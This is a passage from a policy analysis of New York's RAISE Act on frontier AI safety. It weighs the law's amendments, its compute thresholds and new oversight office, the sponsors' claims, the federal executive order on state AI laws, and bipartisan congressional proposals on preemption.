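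Salib has the stronger argument about vagueness, and the bill's $100 million threshold already exempted most small companies. The reply is weaker on whether the paperwork would make anyone safer, because it relied on the bill's other main duty, to act reasonably about the risk of disaster, which was dropped in the negotiations with Hochul.

The final law addresses several of Frazier's objections by requiring less. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* quoted Ranjit Singh, of the think tank Data & Society, saying in October 2025 that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted the word "reasonable". That interpretation matters much less now that the ban on unreasonably risky releases is gone. The heavier duties now fall only on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue, and the state has a specialist office. The legislature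 had already dropped the audit before Salib replied.

However, Frazier's worry about fines has grown. The maximum for a first violation is now $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could be fined. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King calls the stakes "modest".

### Lowering a standard, lawfully

An example shows what the attorney general could and couldn't do. Suppose a large developer's published plan promises that an outside laboratory will spend six weeks testing each new model for help with biological weapons. After a rival announces a launch, the developer rewrites the plan so that its own staff will do the testing in two weeks. It explains that similar models are already on the market and the added risk is small.

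According to the New York State Senate's December 2025 release, the law requires developers to comply with their plans and publish a justification for any change within 30 days. This developer has done both. It would have broken the law by skipping the outside tests while the old plan was in force, but it can go ahead because it rewrote the plan first.

The attorney general could still sue if the explanation was late, missing or false. The company could be penalized for claiming that the added risk was small if it knew from its own tests that the risk was large. But the state can't require the company to restore the six weeks, and a poor reason is not in itself a violation. The 30 days also mean that the public may learn the reason only after the model is released.

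Under the text Hochul signed in December 2025, the attorney general could at least have argued that releasing the model created an unreasonable risk. Under S. 10456, the state could set a minimum that the two-week test might fail. The current law gives the public only a record of the change and the company's excuse for it, which is far less than a seatbelt standard. Still, that record could embarrass a company or give a legislator evidence for a stricter law, and outsiders couldn't count on getting one when the plans were voluntary.

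### Models below the threshold

The sponsors presented the bill as a law for the "most advanced systems". On the Senate floor, Gounardes said he was talking about technology at "the highest level of computing power". These two descriptions no longer refer to the same set of systems.

In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic clarified that this count includes the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). New York's law also counts those stages, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains, so most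 of those Claude models are not legally frontier models in the state.

Anthropic itself probably can't escape the law this way. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, and a reply to the LessWrong post pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it. But some duties apply only to particular models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a transparency report that developers must publish for their frontier models. Anthropic could apparently release a model that advanced the frontier but fell below the threshold without having to publish that report, though it might publish one anyway.

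The gap is likely to widen as developers learn to get more out of the same computation. Increasingly capable models will fit under a fixed limit, and a very efficient company might never cross it. The RAISE Act 2.0 would still cover such a company if it had spent enough, because that bill sets its threshold by spending. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss reflects a model's abilities more closely than a count of operations does, but it leaves out whatever the model learns in later stages, and Kaplan sees several drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

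### From four duties to a new office

In May 2025 Bores and Gounardes summed up the bill as four simple responsibilities for companies: write a safety plan, have a third party audit it, disclose serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The legislature cut the audit and the employee protection, and Gounardes's office left both out of its June 12 summary.

The sponsors' view of regulators changed more abruptly. In the op-ed, they cited the fact that the bill did not "establish a new regulatory entity" as proof of its flexibility. Encode also promoted the lack of a new regulator as an advantage. The December release lists a "new, dedicated office" first among the protections that New York has and California lacks, but does not explain why a regulator had become an advantage. It also credits the law with increasing fines for repeat violations, which is true only in comparison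 with California, since the maximum in the June bill was ten times higher.

There is a decent case for the change, even if the sponsors didn't make it, because an office with its own staff and fees can do some of the checking the auditors would have done. But the op-ed had promised transparency about how companies manage severe risks, and much of what the new office receives will be secret. According to PolicyRisk, which summarizes legislation, incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the large developers' quarterly risk summaries are also confidential. The public will see the safety plans but will depend on the office to notice when a company's private reports don't match them.

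## The argument that states must act when Congress does not

Gounardes argues that New York can't wait for Congress to regulate frontier models, though many people who want safety rules would prefer federal ones. In his view the danger is urgent and Congress has set no safety standard, so if it also blocked state laws, there would be no rules at all. In September 2025 he and Bores added that California and New York could together set a standard for the whole country.

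The evidence for urgency is about what AI models can do. The rest of the argument depends on events in Washington, where much has changed since Gounardes first made it.

### The ten-year ban and the "de facto national standard"

In May 2025, House Republicans put a provision in a tax bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Gounardes and Bores replied on May 12 that AI changes too fast for anyone to declare it safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade. They warned of a "10-year regulatory vacuum". That description was fair because the ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

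Three days later Gounardes joined more than fifty other New York legislators in a letter asking the Speaker of the House to drop the provision. The legislators called AI a bipartisan issue and offered to work with the Speaker on it, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (2025), which quotes the letter.

Opposition was broad outside New York too. The National Conference of State Legislatures called a later Senate version "misguided" in a statement reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, with nearly every Republican senator voting as Gounardes wanted. But by November, House Republican leaders were again considering preemption (the displacement of state law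 by federal law), this time through the annual defense bill, according to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

Between those two attempts Newsom signed SB 53, and the sponsors' argument became more ambitious. Gounardes and Bores wrote that "in the absence of federal leadership" the two states could create "a new, de facto national standard". This is plausible for frontier models because a developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily vary how carefully it tests the model from state to state. Once it publishes a safety plan for one state, people in every state can read it.

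If two states can set rules for the whole country, however, people in the other forty-eight must live with the choices of legislators they never elected, which is one of the main complaints of those who want a federal law. The argument also strengthens the objection that a New York copy of California's law is redundant, since California's law alone could set the standard.

### Anthropic's deadline

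In their op-ed, Bores and Gounardes used Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, an essay from the end of October 2024, to argue that Congress would be too slow. They wrote that the company had called for regulation "by April 2026 at the latest". Anthropic had urged governments to act within eighteen months, which matches the April 2026 date, but the sponsors added the words "at the latest".

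They were less careful in quoting Anthropic on the states. They included its statement that "urgency may demand it is instead developed by individual states", but left out the first half of the sentence, where the company wrote that regulation would "ideally happen at the federal level". Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic described state law as a backstop and noted that a federal law could preempt it. So Anthropic supported state action there as a second choice while Congress does nothing, but did not argue for keeping state laws in place once Congress has passed a good law.

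Anthropic was right to worry about the pace of Congress. By the end of April 2026, the governors of California and New York had signed frontier AI laws, but Congress had passed no equivalent. The company has since moved closer to Gounardes's position. In June 2026, Amodei published the company's view that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Anthropic (2026) added in that proposal that even a strong federal law should displace state rules only on the subjects it covers, such as testing for catastrophic risk.

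### The executive order and two factual claims

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and make the states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. Other agencies must consider whether to withhold grants from states that won't promise to stop enforcing such laws.

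The order also requires the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones, which is potentially the most direct threat to the RAISE Act. It requires the Federal Trade Commission to explain when existing consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

None of this voids a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote within days that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws. A state might lose money or have to defend itself in court, but its law would stay in force unless a court or Congress intervened. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, which she could hardly have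 done if the order had banned state AI laws.

"Ban" was the wrong word for the order. Gounardes's office used it in the headlines and introductions of its December releases. In the quoted part of his December 11 statement, Gounardes called the order "reckless" and "autocratic" but did not call it a ban.

The order could still weaken state laws without voiding any. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version lacked many of the original safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have been the reason for the change, but a state facing such suits could retreat without losing in court. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted, and EPIC replied that the commission had no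 such power.

The other doubtful claim comes from the joint release of December 8, in which Gounardes and Bores called their bill the "first-in-the-nation RAISE Act". The bill was not yet law, while Newsom had signed California's SB 53 ten weeks earlier, and both sponsors had congratulated the state the day he signed it. The RAISE Act was also not the first frontier safety bill to pass a state legislature, because California's legislature had passed SB 1047 in 2024, although it was vetoed. Gounardes and Bores could have said that New York's bill would be the first such law to forbid unreasonably risky releases, but Hochul was then negotiating the changes that removed that ban.

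### From "smart, responsible" rules to "bought and sold"

In May 2025 the sponsors usually said they wanted "smart, responsible" regulation. They called the ten-year ban "abdication", a harsh word, but one aimed at the policy and its likely effects. By the end of July Gounardes and Bores were attacking their opponents' honesty, accusing Big Tech and venture capitalists of "spending big money on a disinformation campaign" against the bill. On December 8 they suggested that Trump might sell the federal government "to the highest bidder". Three days later Gounardes, speaking for himself, said that Trump was "bought and sold by Big Tech" and that Republicans' only goal was to enrich "the oligarchs who control them".

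The ten-year ban was a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Andreessen Horowitz also belonged to the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and investors that sent New York legislators a memo against the RAISE Act, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million and backing from AI executives, chose Bores as its first target when he was running for Congress. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the big technology companies, congratulated him on being targeted.

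Disinformation is harder to establish, because it means deliberate falsehood. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* claimed that the act "will subject startups to the same burdens as Big Tech". That was wrong for almost every startup, since the bill applied only to developers with more than $100 million in computing costs. The network did mention the threshold, and objected to the way the bill added up costs over time. Most of its other warnings, such as businesses leaving New York, were predictions, which can be wrong without being dishonest.

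The sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, were careless about the same threshold. They wrote in the op-ed that the bill covered only companies spending "hundreds of millions of dollars annually", but the actual test was $100 million in total. If that was an honest mistake, they should have accepted that their opponents could make one too.

"Bought and sold" is a charge that Trump acted in return for money or support. Companies wanted preemption, spent heavily on politics and got an order that favored them, which is equally consistent with a deal and with a president who already agreed with them. The order's stated reasons are that American companies must win a race against foreign adversaries and that fifty sets of rules would burden startups. Those reasons may be poor or insincere, but Gounardes gave no evidence of a deal.

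### The case for federal rules

Someone who distrusts Trump and the AI companies could still want Congress to set the rules. Anthropic's 2024 essay gave three reasons: a federal law would be the same in every state, it could draw on the government's knowledge of bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and it would strengthen the United States in negotiations with other countries. The executive order also objects on constitutional grounds that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce.

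The argument from expertise is probably the best of these. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services is unlikely to see classified intelligence about who is trying to build a biological weapon, and it may struggle to tell whether a company's tests ask the right questions. This matters little while the office mainly collects plans and reports, but it would matter much more if the office had to set the limits on computing power in Gounardes's RAISE Act 2.0.

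The complaint about conflicting state laws is weaker against the current RAISE Act, which is so close to California's law that a company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter rule. Startups are also mostly exempt. But Gounardes's newer bills would make New York's law less like California's, so the complaint would become stronger as more of them passed.

The RAISE Act covers only models with some connection to New York, which may help it in court against a challenge based on interstate commerce, but almost any popular model has such a connection. As of the end of November 2026, neither the Justice Department's task force nor the trade commission's theory had led to a court ruling on whether federal law or the Constitution overrides state AI rules.

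States could help enforce a federal standard. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, cites the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy, under which states help enforce national rules. Under Trahan's plan, state attorneys general could sue AI developers for violating the federal standard and choose to receive the companies' confidential reports. This would address the fear that an administration friendly to the companies would not enforce the standard, but not the risk that Congress sets a weak standard and then neglects it for years, which is the better reason for letting states go further.

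### Did Republicans have "no plan"?

Gounardes said on December 11, 2025 that "Republicans have no plan to create a national AI safety standard". The order issued that day did call for a national law, but a "minimally burdensome" one. It listed children, speech, copyright and communities as things to protect and did not mention catastrophic risk. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 also called for a minimally burdensome law. If Gounardes meant that Trump had no plan to make frontier models safe, he had a good case at the time.

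Within six months, that statement was no longer true of Republicans in general. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, joined Trahan in releasing a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which it defines as death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost $1 million a day.

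Those revenue and harm thresholds match the ones in the amended RAISE Act, but the daily fines are much higher than New York's. The sponsors' hope for a de facto national standard had partly come true, since members of both parties were proposing to write very similar rules into federal law.

In exchange, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office listed New York's law among those the bill would "federalize", but did not clearly explain how that differed from preemption. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

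Gounardes's argument of May 2025 doesn't fully apply to this proposal, which would replace state duties with federal ones instead of leaving a vacuum, and would preempt state law for three years instead of ten. He could still argue that three years is a long time in AI and that a state should be free to respond to new dangers. But that argument is about the quality of the federal standard, and in these statements he never specified what standard would be good enough.

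He also can't blame the delay on Republicans alone. According to Institute for Law & AI commentary on the draft, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before he persuaded Trahan. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported a week after the release that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft and the party was split between compromise and much broader regulation.

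In late July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Those are the subjects of the RAISE Act and of S. 10373, Gounardes's bill to restore outside checks. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

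Gounardes's premise that Congress has not set a national AI safety standard is still true. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some Republicans do now want a national standard. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on November 19 to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

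Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this may change after January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Trahan now proposes "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones standing. That would remove most of Carson's objection and probably leave room for the RAISE Act 2.0. The existing RAISE Act is a harder case. A state law can be stricter than the federal one on reporting deadlines but weaker on fines, so somebody would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule. The bill would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.
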